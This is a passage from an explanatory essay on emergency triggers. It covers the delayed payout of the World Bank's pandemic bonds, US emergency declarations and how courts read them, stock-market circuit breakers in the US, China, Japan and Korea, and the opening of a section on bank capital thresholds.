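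The Bank's facility also included a "cash window", a smaller pot of donors' money that a steering body could spend at its discretion. The window provided $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019. Transfers took only days once the steering body approved them.

Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that critics of the trigger should instead have disputed which events the insurance covered, because the Bank had designed it for epidemics in several countries and this one stayed almost entirely in one. That is a fair reading of the contract, but the contract still did not fit the facility's purpose of helping to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics. The insurance could pay only after an outbreak had crossed a border and killed 20 people on the other side. Madhav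 and colleagues also warn against designing a trigger around the most recent disaster. The West African epidemic had spread through three countries, so a second-country condition would have looked harmless to anyone who had that epidemic in mind.

### COVID-19: the payout set against the spread

For COVID-19 the conditions were eventually met. The bonds' clock started on 31 December 2019, when China informed WHO of the outbreak.

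| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC | 30 |
| 24 March | The 12-week waiting period ends | 84 |
| 31 March | The growth condition is first satisfied | 91 |
| 16 April | AIR reports that all conditions are met | 107 |
| 27 April | The steering body allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them | 274 |

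Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) says the virus had killed almost 150,000 people before AIR issued its report. The Bank pointed instead to the poorest countries, which had only 4,653 cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. That implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, which fits the end of March, when the growth condition first held. By the time of AIR's report, the world total was about two million. The Bank still had a point, since the epidemic in most of the recipient countries was at an early stage, as far as testing could show. Meenan replies in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe international crisis had been clear much earlier.

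Much of the wait before April was deliberate. Early case counts fluctuate, and Meenan suggests that the designers may have chosen 12 weeks to let them settle. AIR then needed two weeks of data to test for growth. Waiting can make an epidemic much more expensive to control. By WHO's estimates, an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The Center for Global Development noted that the cost had risen about a hundredfold in roughly the time the facility needed to pay out.

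The slowest stage was transferring the money after the automatic part had finished. Up to 156 days passed between the allocation and the last transfer, compared with 107 days to satisfy the trigger. Madhav and colleagues want future schemes to shorten this stage and state in advance how the money will be divided.

### Whom the conditions protected

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, read the 386-page prospectus and concluded that the delay was built in. She said the triggers "had to be late and they had to be convoluted" to make a payout less likely. Investors earned $96 million in interest before they lost any capital. Twice as many investors wanted the bonds as could buy them, which suggests that the terms were generous.

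Meenan doubts that investors insisted on the growth condition, the most complicated part. Nobody had sold such a bond before, so investors would not have missed the condition, and a formula they could not easily follow gave them a reason to charge more. He thinks cost is a more likely explanation, because each extra condition makes a payout rarer and so lowers the premium. If he is right, the condition saved donors money by reducing cover for countries that might need it. Madhav and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation, that proof of growth would show the money was still needed when it arrived.

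The Bank argued that the insurance did what the contract promised. It protected against rapidly growing, cross-border outbreaks, and the Bank had chosen the triggers with WHO from historical data. Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, said in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* that the facility was meant to fill a gap between the initial outbreak and large-scale relief. But Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, had told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, even though the contract required hundreds of deaths.

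The Bank could also point out that the poorest countries received $195.84 million, while donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. The Center for Global Development responded that a winning lottery ticket may still have been a bad bet, and argued that the Bank did not need insurance. The Bank was paying about $36 million a year to protect itself against a loss of about $430 million, yet its lending had changed by more than $430 million in eight of the previous nine years. It could have lent or given the money when an outbreak began.

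The Center did not reject all automatic triggers. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance scheme announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments record at once. A death from a new virus, by contrast, enters the statistics only after a laboratory has identified the cause and a government has reported the death.

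In April 2019 the Bank was looking for a modelling company to help design a second facility. By June 2020 it had shelved the plan, and the insurance lapsed when the bonds matured that July. The Bank gave no reason, but Tacheva and colleagues think the late and missing payouts are the most plausible one. Price may also have mattered. Investors had bought the bonds partly because they expected epidemics to have little effect on the stock market, and COVID-19 had just hurt both bonds and stocks. Daniel Clarke, in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, called the decision a major step backwards in the middle of a pandemic.

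Later funds have returned to expert judgement. In 2024 the vaccine alliance Gavi created a $500 million fund to secure vaccines within days of a PHEIC, and a committee makes the final decision. The board of the World Bank-hosted Pandemic Fund (2025) also considers emergency money mainly when a PHEIC is declared. Relying on expert judgement avoids the growth formula but revives the suspicion that surrounded phase 6. Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if they know that money depends on it, and that the problem is worse if their own agency receives some of the money. WHO received some of the 2020 payout.

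## United States emergency declarations, before and after COVID-19

WHO's COVID-19 declaration of 30 January 2020 gave governments advice, while the one US health secretary Alex Azar made the next day gave his own department extra legal powers. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) explains that Congress has scattered emergency powers through many statutes, and that most are standby authorities the president activates by declaring an emergency. A Senate committee counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973. Officials who declare an emergency therefore activate powers that Congress may have written decades earlier for other dangers, and they have to establish very little first.

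### What an official must find

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency after consulting such health officials "as may be necessary". The secretary must find that a disease presents a public health emergency or that one otherwise exists, which is nearly circular. The declaration lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times. It allows the secretary to make grants, reassign staff and waive some reporting deadlines. The secretary can relax Medicare and Medicaid rules for hospitals only if the president has also declared an emergency or major disaster.

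The president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. The president must now publish the declaration and name the statutes he intends to use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. But the act never defines an emergency, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out. Although some of the statutes add their own conditions, nearly 100 provisions have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself, according to Diamond (2026) in *One Emergency After Another*.

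The PREP Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against the people who make, distribute and administer vaccines, drugs and tests. The health secretary activates it by declaring that a disease is a public health emergency or that there is a credible risk of it becoming one. The secretary also chooses when the protection ends, and courts cannot review the declaration. People who suffer serious injuries can apply to a federal compensation programme but can sue only for wilful misconduct.

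All three laws have discretionary triggers, with no numerical threshold to constrain the official who decides.

### The COVID-19 declarations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | Azar declares a public health emergency under section 319, effective from 27 January |
| 4 February 2020 | Azar makes a separate finding that lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issue emergency authorizations for tests |
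| 10 March 2020 | Azar issues a PREP Act declaration, effective from 4 February |
| 13 March 2020 | President Trump declares a national emergency |
| 20 March 2020 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues a border order under Title 42 |
| 10 April 2023 | President Biden signs a resolution ending the national emergency |
| 11 May 2023 | The public health emergency and the Title 42 expulsions end |

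Azar declared an emergency within a day of WHO, but hospitals waited another six weeks for the presidential declaration that allowed him to relax Medicare rules. Trump also ordered companies to produce medical supplies in 2020, under a law that requires none of these declarations.

Health secretaries renewed the public health emergency 13 times, and several powers outlasted it. The PREP Act protection continued, and the health department later extended it to the end of 2029. The FDA's emergency authorizations for tests, treatments and vaccines also stayed valid, because they rested on separate findings. Congress had already passed a law to keep Medicare's wider coverage of remote medical appointments. Some of this was justified, because people were still taking COVID-19 vaccines and withdrawing every authorization on one day in May would have removed useful products from clinics. But the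 public could learn little from the end of the declared emergency about which emergency powers the government still held.

### How an emergency power slowed testing

Hospital and university laboratories often develop their own tests. The FDA maintained that it could regulate these tests, but for decades it had generally let laboratories use them without prior review. Azar's finding of 4 February 2020 activated a faster route to market for products without full approval, but it also added a step for these laboratories, because the FDA then expected them to obtain an emergency authorization before using their own coronavirus tests on patients.

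The FDA authorized the CDC's test that same day, and the CDC began sending kits to state laboratories. Many could not get the kits to work properly because one component gave unreliable results. Other laboratories had their own tests but no permission to use them. On 24 February, the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use tests they had developed. Five days later, the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start using a test once they had validated it, and to apply for authorization within 15 working days.

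Nobody knows how many infections went undetected during those 25 days because of the extra step, since the faulty kits and the CDC's narrow rules on whom to test also limited detection. The FDA had reason to be cautious. After it let companies sell antibody tests without authorization in March 2020, many inaccurate ones reached the market, and it tightened the rules in May. But the FDA had left the country with no ready alternative if the one test it relied on failed. This case fits none of the four activation failures, because Azar acted early and the problem was what followed from his finding.

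### Emergencies that do not end

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed at least 47 of them in the previous year, so more than half of the emergencies declared under the act were still in force. Twelve were over 20 years old. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981. In August 2026, President Trump declared another, over the electricity grid, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*.

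Presidents have renewed the post-9/11 emergency for 25 consecutive years, according to Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026). Renewing it takes little effort. The president's 2024 notice, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, gives the reason in one clause, "Because the terrorist threat continues".

A long-running emergency is not necessarily a lingering activation. Most of these declarations support sanctions, and a president must keep the emergency in force to keep a foreign government's assets frozen. The yearly expiry also ends emergencies when a president has no use for the powers. President Obama declared a national emergency over influenza in October 2009, and it appears to have lapsed because nobody renewed it. But an expiry date does little when the person who benefits from the power also decides whether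 to renew it.

Under the 1976 act, a simple majority in both chambers of Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber cancel an official's decision to suspend a deportation. It ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply. Ending an emergency over the president's veto now takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him. Congress was able to end the COVID-19 national emergency in 2023 only because Biden signed the resolution.

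The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue. The Preamble notes that Congress has practically never done so.

Lingering emergency powers harmed people most at the border. A 1944 provision in Title 42 of the US Code lets health officials bar people from entering the country if they might introduce a dangerous disease. Under the CDC's March 2020 order, border agents expelled migrants about 2.8 million times, often without letting them apply for asylum. The number of people expelled was lower because some crossed repeatedly. Many public health experts objected early on that the policy did little to control a virus already spreading inside the United States.

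In April 2022 the CDC concluded that the order was no longer necessary and announced that it would end on 23 May. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana kept it in force because the CDC had not first invited public comment. In November another federal judge ruled the policy unlawful. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling by five votes to four in December, and the expulsions continued until the public health emergency ended, almost a year after the CDC had planned to stop them. The CDC had imposed the order quickly and without public comment, but it could not withdraw it in the same way.

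### How courts read broad powers

Judges seldom ask whether a declared emergency is real. Diamond writes that they often treat the question as political and therefore outside their role. They have been more willing to ask whether the statute allows the actions the government then took.

One such case concerned evictions. After Congress's temporary ban expired in July 2020, the CDC issued its own that September and later extended it under Biden. It relied on another 1944 provision, which authorizes measures that officials judge necessary to stop disease spreading between states and gives examples such as fumigation, disinfection and pest extermination. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the ban by six votes to three, finding that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its authority. The majority thought Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the agency power over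 landlords across most of the country. The dissenters replied that the provision's wording was broad and that infections were surging.

Two years later the Court rejected Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a statute that lets officials "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

Starting in early 2025, Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). These included a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises mainly abroad, and it lets the president "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the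 act does not authorize tariffs. The act's long list of powers does not mention duties, and no president had used it to impose them before.

The six justices disagreed about how far to take this reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and two others applied the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from it, quoting Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. It is therefore unsettled whether courts will read every emergency law this strictly.

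The Court did not decide whether a long-standing trade deficit is an emergency. The president ended the tariffs the same day but renewed the trade emergency a month later, according to the Brennan Center's list, so it remains available for other uses. Importers had paid the tariffs for about a year before the ruling, much as the CDC's eviction ban had lasted almost a year before the Court blocked it.

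### Whether the speed is worth the risk

The case for broad powers is that a legislature cannot foresee every danger or meet fast enough to deal with it. John Locke made this argument in 1689. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the law professor Michael McConnell traces it to Alexander Hamilton, who valued a single executive for "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". COVID-19 gave the argument some support. The FDA authorized the first vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and manufacturers already had protection from lawsuits. If Congress had listed the permitted responses in detail beforehand, it might well have left out something that officials later needed.

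McConnell nevertheless thinks presidents now act without Congress's permission. Presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. McConnell counts about 20 by Trump in little more than five years in office. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many of these powers "near-blank checks". Diamond's main example is the energy emergency of January 2025. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. At the same time, the administration was obstructing new wind farms, which made little sense if energy was as scarce as it had claimed.

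About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored how easily each constitution lets a government declare an emergency and how much power the executive gains. They compared these scores with deaths in natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power had more deaths, and the difference was larger where declaring an emergency was easier. The economists had not expected this result, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

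The comparison weakens the assumption that a stronger executive saves lives in a disaster, but it cannot prove that the powers increase deaths. Countries with weak institutions may both write stronger emergency provisions and handle disasters badly, and no measure of severity fully captures how hard a flood or earthquake was to handle. The study also covers constitutions, while American emergency powers come almost entirely from ordinary statutes.

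Speed matters most in the first days of an emergency, so it hardly justifies letting a president renew one alone for decades. A bipartisan bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would have let the president declare a national emergency immediately but ended it after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. Under current law, a president can continue an emergency with the support of just over a third of one chamber, whereas the bill would have required a majority in both. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, and it reached the House floor that December, but the House never voted on it.

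## Stock-market circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices have fallen by a set percentage and lets it resume after a set time. By contrast, the president decides when a national emergency starts and, in practice, when it ends. American exchanges have had a market-wide circuit breaker since 1988, and it has halted trading on five days.

### The crash of October 1987

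On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. President Reagan had a task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady investigate. The task force concluded that trading had in effect been halting already, as orders went unfilled and systems failed (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). It thought halts agreed in advance by the stock, options and futures exchanges would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

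A halt is meant to gain time. Brokers can announce how many shares are for sale and find buyers who had not been watching. Investors can check whether a rumour is true. Traders who bought with borrowed money can meet their margin calls (demands for more cash as security when prices fall), and their lenders can find out who is still solvent before trading resumes.

Some economists objected to circuit breakers from the start. Moser (1990), in a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago journal, argued that a halt cuts off the flow of prices that futures traders depend on and removes a means of managing risk, just when they may need both.

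### The present US rule

The current thresholds date from 2012 and use the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. Exchanges measure each fall from the previous day's close. The last column shows each threshold as an index level, assuming a previous close of 5,000.

| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Index level after a close of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt | 4,650 |
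| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt | 4,350 |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | 4,000 |

Suppose the index drops to 4,650 at 11:00 a.m. Trading stops everywhere until 11:15. If the index then recovers to 4,800 and falls back to 4,640 at 1:00 p.m., trading continues, because each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. A fall to 4,350 at 2:00 p.m. triggers the second halt, but the same fall at 3:30 p.m. would not, and trading could continue until the normal close at 4:00 p.m. If the index finished the day at 4,400, the first threshold for the next day would be 4,092.

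A group of exchange representatives, with advisers from investment and trading firms, reviewed the rule and described how it works in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (March 2021). A central data processor publishes the day's three levels each morning and receives a new index value every second from 9:30. When the index crosses a level, the processor alerts the exchanges, which halt more than 9,000 stocks and funds.

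### Thresholds too low in 1997 and too high in 2010

The original 1988 rule measured falls in points. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow lost 250 points and for two hours if it lost 400, then falls of about 12 and 19 percent. Share prices rose for years afterward, but the thresholds stayed the same. By late 1996 a fall of only 4.1 percent would have halted the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted halts only for declines of "historic proportions". In January 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, and prices kept rising.

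The rule had still never halted trading. On 14 October 1997 Susan Phillips, a governor of the Federal Reserve, questioned its reputation as a success. She pointed out in *Circuit Breakers* (1997) that nobody had experience of restarting a halted market.

On 27 October 1997, the Dow was down 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, triggering the second threshold and closing the market 30 minutes early. The first halt had come after a fall of 4.54 percent, which the Dow had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The SEC told Congress in 1998 that the markets had been "working efficiently" when the halts began.

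This was a false activation. It happened because the exchanges had set the thresholds as fixed numbers of points while the index kept rising. The MWCB Working Group also reports a belief that selling after the first halt may have increased because the two thresholds were close together and traders faced an early close at the second. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher, at 10, 20 and 30 percent.

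Those thresholds did not trigger a halt in the next crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow plunged within minutes to about 9 percent below its previous close, short of the 10 percent needed for a first-level halt, then recovered almost as fast. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the plunge began at 2:32 p.m. and the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30.

Some shares also fell much further than the index. About 14 percent of securities dropped by 10 percent or more from their 2:40 price, and some traded at a penny. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review for the British government, notes that more than 300 traded at 60 percent or more below their earlier price. One automatic pause did take effect at about 2:45, when the Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds after a rapid fall of 5 percent. Prices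 began to rise soon afterwards, although the timing alone cannot prove that the pause was responsible.

The exchanges then lowered the market-wide thresholds to the present 7, 13 and 20 percent, extended the hours in which they apply, and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500.

### Halts in single stocks, and August 2015

They also introduced halts for individual securities, because the collapse of a single share would not trigger a market-wide halt. Under the "limit up-limit down" plan, each security may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes.

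These pauses caused trouble on 24 August 2015. After a slump in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 fell a little over 5 percent in the first minutes of trading, too little for a market-wide halt. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day. Most of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not value a basket when some of its shares had not opened or were paused. Some funds therefore sold far below what their holdings were worth. Some also reopened repeatedly at prices that set off another pause.

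Each pause followed the rule, so it is hard to call any one of them a false alarm. The designers had considered a single share falling alone but had given less thought to hundreds of linked securities pausing at different moments. Some exchanges have since changed their rules so that, if the orders waiting at the end of a pause would produce an extreme price, they extend the pause and widen the permitted price range step by step. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020 funds with this safeguard were less likely to pause again soon after reopening than funds without it.

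### The four halts of March 2020

When COVID-19 reached the United States, the market-wide rule had not halted trading since 1997. It then halted trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 percent level.

| March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
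| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The "automatic" halts still depended on people. On each day, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index had fallen 7 percent. CME did not receive the data processor's alert, so its staff halted futures trading by hand when they heard about the halt on the call, about a minute late. Traders bought and sold some 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

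The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But this evidence cannot show what would have happened on those mornings without a halt, and the exchanges were evaluating their own rule.

Other research is more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used records of individual trades and found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The exchanges' trade association reached a similar result in *The World Federation of Exchanges New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective*. Returns stabilised and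 selling pressure eased after the halts, but trading became more expensive, as Investment Executive reported. The halts seem to have brought buyers back, which was one of their original purposes, but the index still went lower after every halt.

Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening because the fall had begun overnight. Futures had already hit their own 5 percent limit on those three nights, so their price could not fall further to show how much lower investors thought shares should go. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7 percent, and after a halt it now restarts futures five minutes before stocks so that stock traders have a price to go by. The SEC made the 2012 thresholds permanent in 2022. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by the trading firm Optiver, proposes also coordinating halts across stocks and futures before the market opens, when the American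 rule does not yet apply.

### China's rule lasted four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

On that first day the index fell 5 percent shortly after one o'clock, triggering a halt. Within about six minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January the index was down 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of opening, and the market closed only a minute or two after the halt ended. Investors had been able to trade for about 15 minutes that day. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, and its spokesman said the rule had not caused the slump but had done more harm than good.

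Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Manufacturing figures were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Still, the speed of the second drop on both days suggests that the circuit breaker's design contributed. After the first halt, prices had to fall only another 2.1 percent (from 95 to 93) to close the market until the next day, so an investor in Shanghai who wanted cash that day had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the market must fall a further 14 percent after the first halt (from 93 to 80) before it closes for the day.

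*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined both days and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. China had adopted much the same arrangement that American exchanges gave up after October 1997, with two low thresholds close together, the second of which closed the market early.

### The magnet effect

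Traders who expect a halt sell before it comes, which can make prices fall faster and bring the halt nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. It matters for any trigger whose indicator depends on the behaviour of people who dislike the consequence. It does not arise when the trigger is a river's height, because the river is unaffected by plans to close the streets.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, presents the best-known model. It compares two imaginary markets that are identical except that one has a circuit breaker. In both, investors disagree about how much shares are worth, and the more optimistic borrow from the others to hold more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because borrowers can sell as soon as prices drop. During a halt they cannot sell, and a further fall in value could leave them unable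 to repay.

As the price nears the threshold, the optimists therefore have to sell shares and pay off their loans. The pessimists must buy those shares, but they will do so only at a price that suits their gloomier view. In the model, the price is already lower than it would be without the rule, because everyone knows this may happen. Close to the threshold, the price also becomes much more volatile, and trading surges.

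Higher volatility by itself makes a halt more likely. If an index is 1 percent above the threshold and its movements over the next hour are random with a standard deviation of 1 percent, it has about a 32 percent chance of reaching the threshold within that hour. If nervous trading doubles the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 62 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the companies.

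According to Chen and colleagues, a trading halt can leave investors better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation, but it harms them if they are trading mainly to share risks, because it prevents them from doing so. Regulators would have to know which kind of trading dominates in a crash, and that is hard to tell from prices.

The evidence outside the model is divided. Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks that were rising towards their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within about 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. The study covered only a few stocks, and its result is more about how the two kinds of limit interact than about the market-wide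 halt alone.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent, then reversed before reaching the 7 percent threshold. On the four halt days it kept falling after the halt but stopped short of 13 percent, at levels that seemed unrelated to either threshold. This is limited evidence, because the magnet effect concerns trading just before a halt, and on 16 March only one second of trading preceded the halt. Only the halt of 18 March followed a long, gradual decline during the day. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the 2021 review, so there are few cases to study.

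Both sets of findings could be right, since American investors risked losing 15 minutes of trading, while Chinese investors risked losing the rest of the day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests on theoretical grounds that tying a halt to volatility instead of a price level would weaken the effect, because traders would have no fixed price to trade ahead of.

### Japan and Korea since 2024

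On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4 percent, and exchanges in Tokyo and Seoul halted trading in some products, according to China Daily's *Japan's Nikkei plunges 12.4% as Tokyo, Seoul apply circuit breakers* (2024). Another fall triggered a halt in Nikkei futures on 7 April 2025, during the global sell-off over American tariffs. Japan applies its circuit breaker to futures and separately limits how far each share's price can move in a day. When the exchange halts futures trading, it also widens the price range allowed afterwards, so the price can continue towards its new level. The Osaka exchange can decline to halt trading if it thinks a halt inappropriate, according to the exchange group JPX.

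South Korea has had by far the most experience with circuit breakers recently. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) sets out the rule. A fall of 8 percent lasting more than a minute halts the market for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute single-price auction follows. A fall of 15 percent triggers a second halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market. On 6 November 2026 the KOSPI, the main index, reached the first threshold three minutes after the opening. It was the tenth Korean circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

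Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes when index futures move sharply. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) counts 49 of these on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in 2008. Market experts cited in the article said the rules, written in 2001, are outdated. A five-minute pause may do little in a market dominated by fast algorithms, and the price movement alone does not show whether anything has gone wrong. The United States abolished its own sidecars in 1999.

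The Korean market was volatile enough to trigger ten halts in a year, so the number of halts does not prove that the threshold is too low. Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, drove the fall of 28 July, so the index partly measured the performance of one industry. But a halt that comes nearly every month is no longer exceptional, and traders may start to plan around it.

American markets were calmer that year. The S&P 500 lost 4.36 percent on 5 November 2026, its worst day since April 2025, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *US stocks plunge, S&P 500 down 4.36 percent* (2026). The drop was well short of the first circuit-breaker threshold.

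### Why an automatic trigger is workable here

A stock index is public and changes every second, so nobody has to report it, and traders and regulators can see at any moment how close a halt is. In March 2020, officials did not have to argue about whether the market had fallen 7 percent. Few other fields have such an indicator. The World Bank's pandemic bonds depended on weeks of death counts from governments, and even a bank's capital ratio normally appears only in quarterly accounts.

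A false activation at 7 percent in New York does little harm because it stops trading for only 15 minutes, so the exchanges can set the threshold low enough to catch most real crashes. China attached a much longer halt to the same percentage, and investors rushed to sell before it began. The rule also sets when the halt ends, so nobody has to announce that the danger has passed, and no official can be blamed for reopening too soon. This removes the usual reasons for keeping an emergency measure in place.

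Exchanges also have the advantage of practice. The data processors rehearse a halt four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of these rehearsals. The exchanges have rewritten the thresholds after each serious failure, which was easier because they could see within a day that something had gone wrong.

A fall in prices does not show what caused it. Chen, as MIT Sloan reported, questioned whether the market needed to pause so often in 2020 when investors were reacting to a real shock and not to a malfunction. A short pause is tolerable in either case. But before closing the market for a week or banning certain trades, someone would have to find out why prices were falling, so the trigger could no longer be automatic.

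## Bank capital thresholds and buffers

A capital ratio is the share of a bank's assets funded with its owners' money instead of borrowing. A bank with $1 billion in loans, $920 million in deposits and $80 million of its owners' money has a ratio of 8 percent, so it can lose $80 million before it has too little left to repay its depositors. Supervisors act when the ratio falls too low, much as exchanges pause trading when a stock index falls too far. But the bank prepares the quarterly figures itself, and if the ratio falls low enough, supervisors close the bank permanently.

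### Prompt corrective action

Bank and thrift failures in the 1980s cost the American deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An earlier GAO report, *Bank Supervision* (1991), examined a sample of 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, the supervisors' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. Supervisors could choose freely among enforcement measures and preferred to work with banks informally.

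Supervisors are reluctant to close a bank because owners, borrowers and local politicians will blame them for it, whereas if they wait, a recovery may spare them the decision. But waiting can be expensive. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose and good reason to gamble, because they keep any gains and the insurance fund bears most of the losses.

In 1991 Congress therefore turned much of the supervisors' discretion into a duty. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prompt corrective action*, aims to resolve banks' problems at the "least possible long-term loss" to the insurance fund. It sorts banks into five categories. These were the thresholds during the financial crisis of 2008, with the main consequences of each:

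| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
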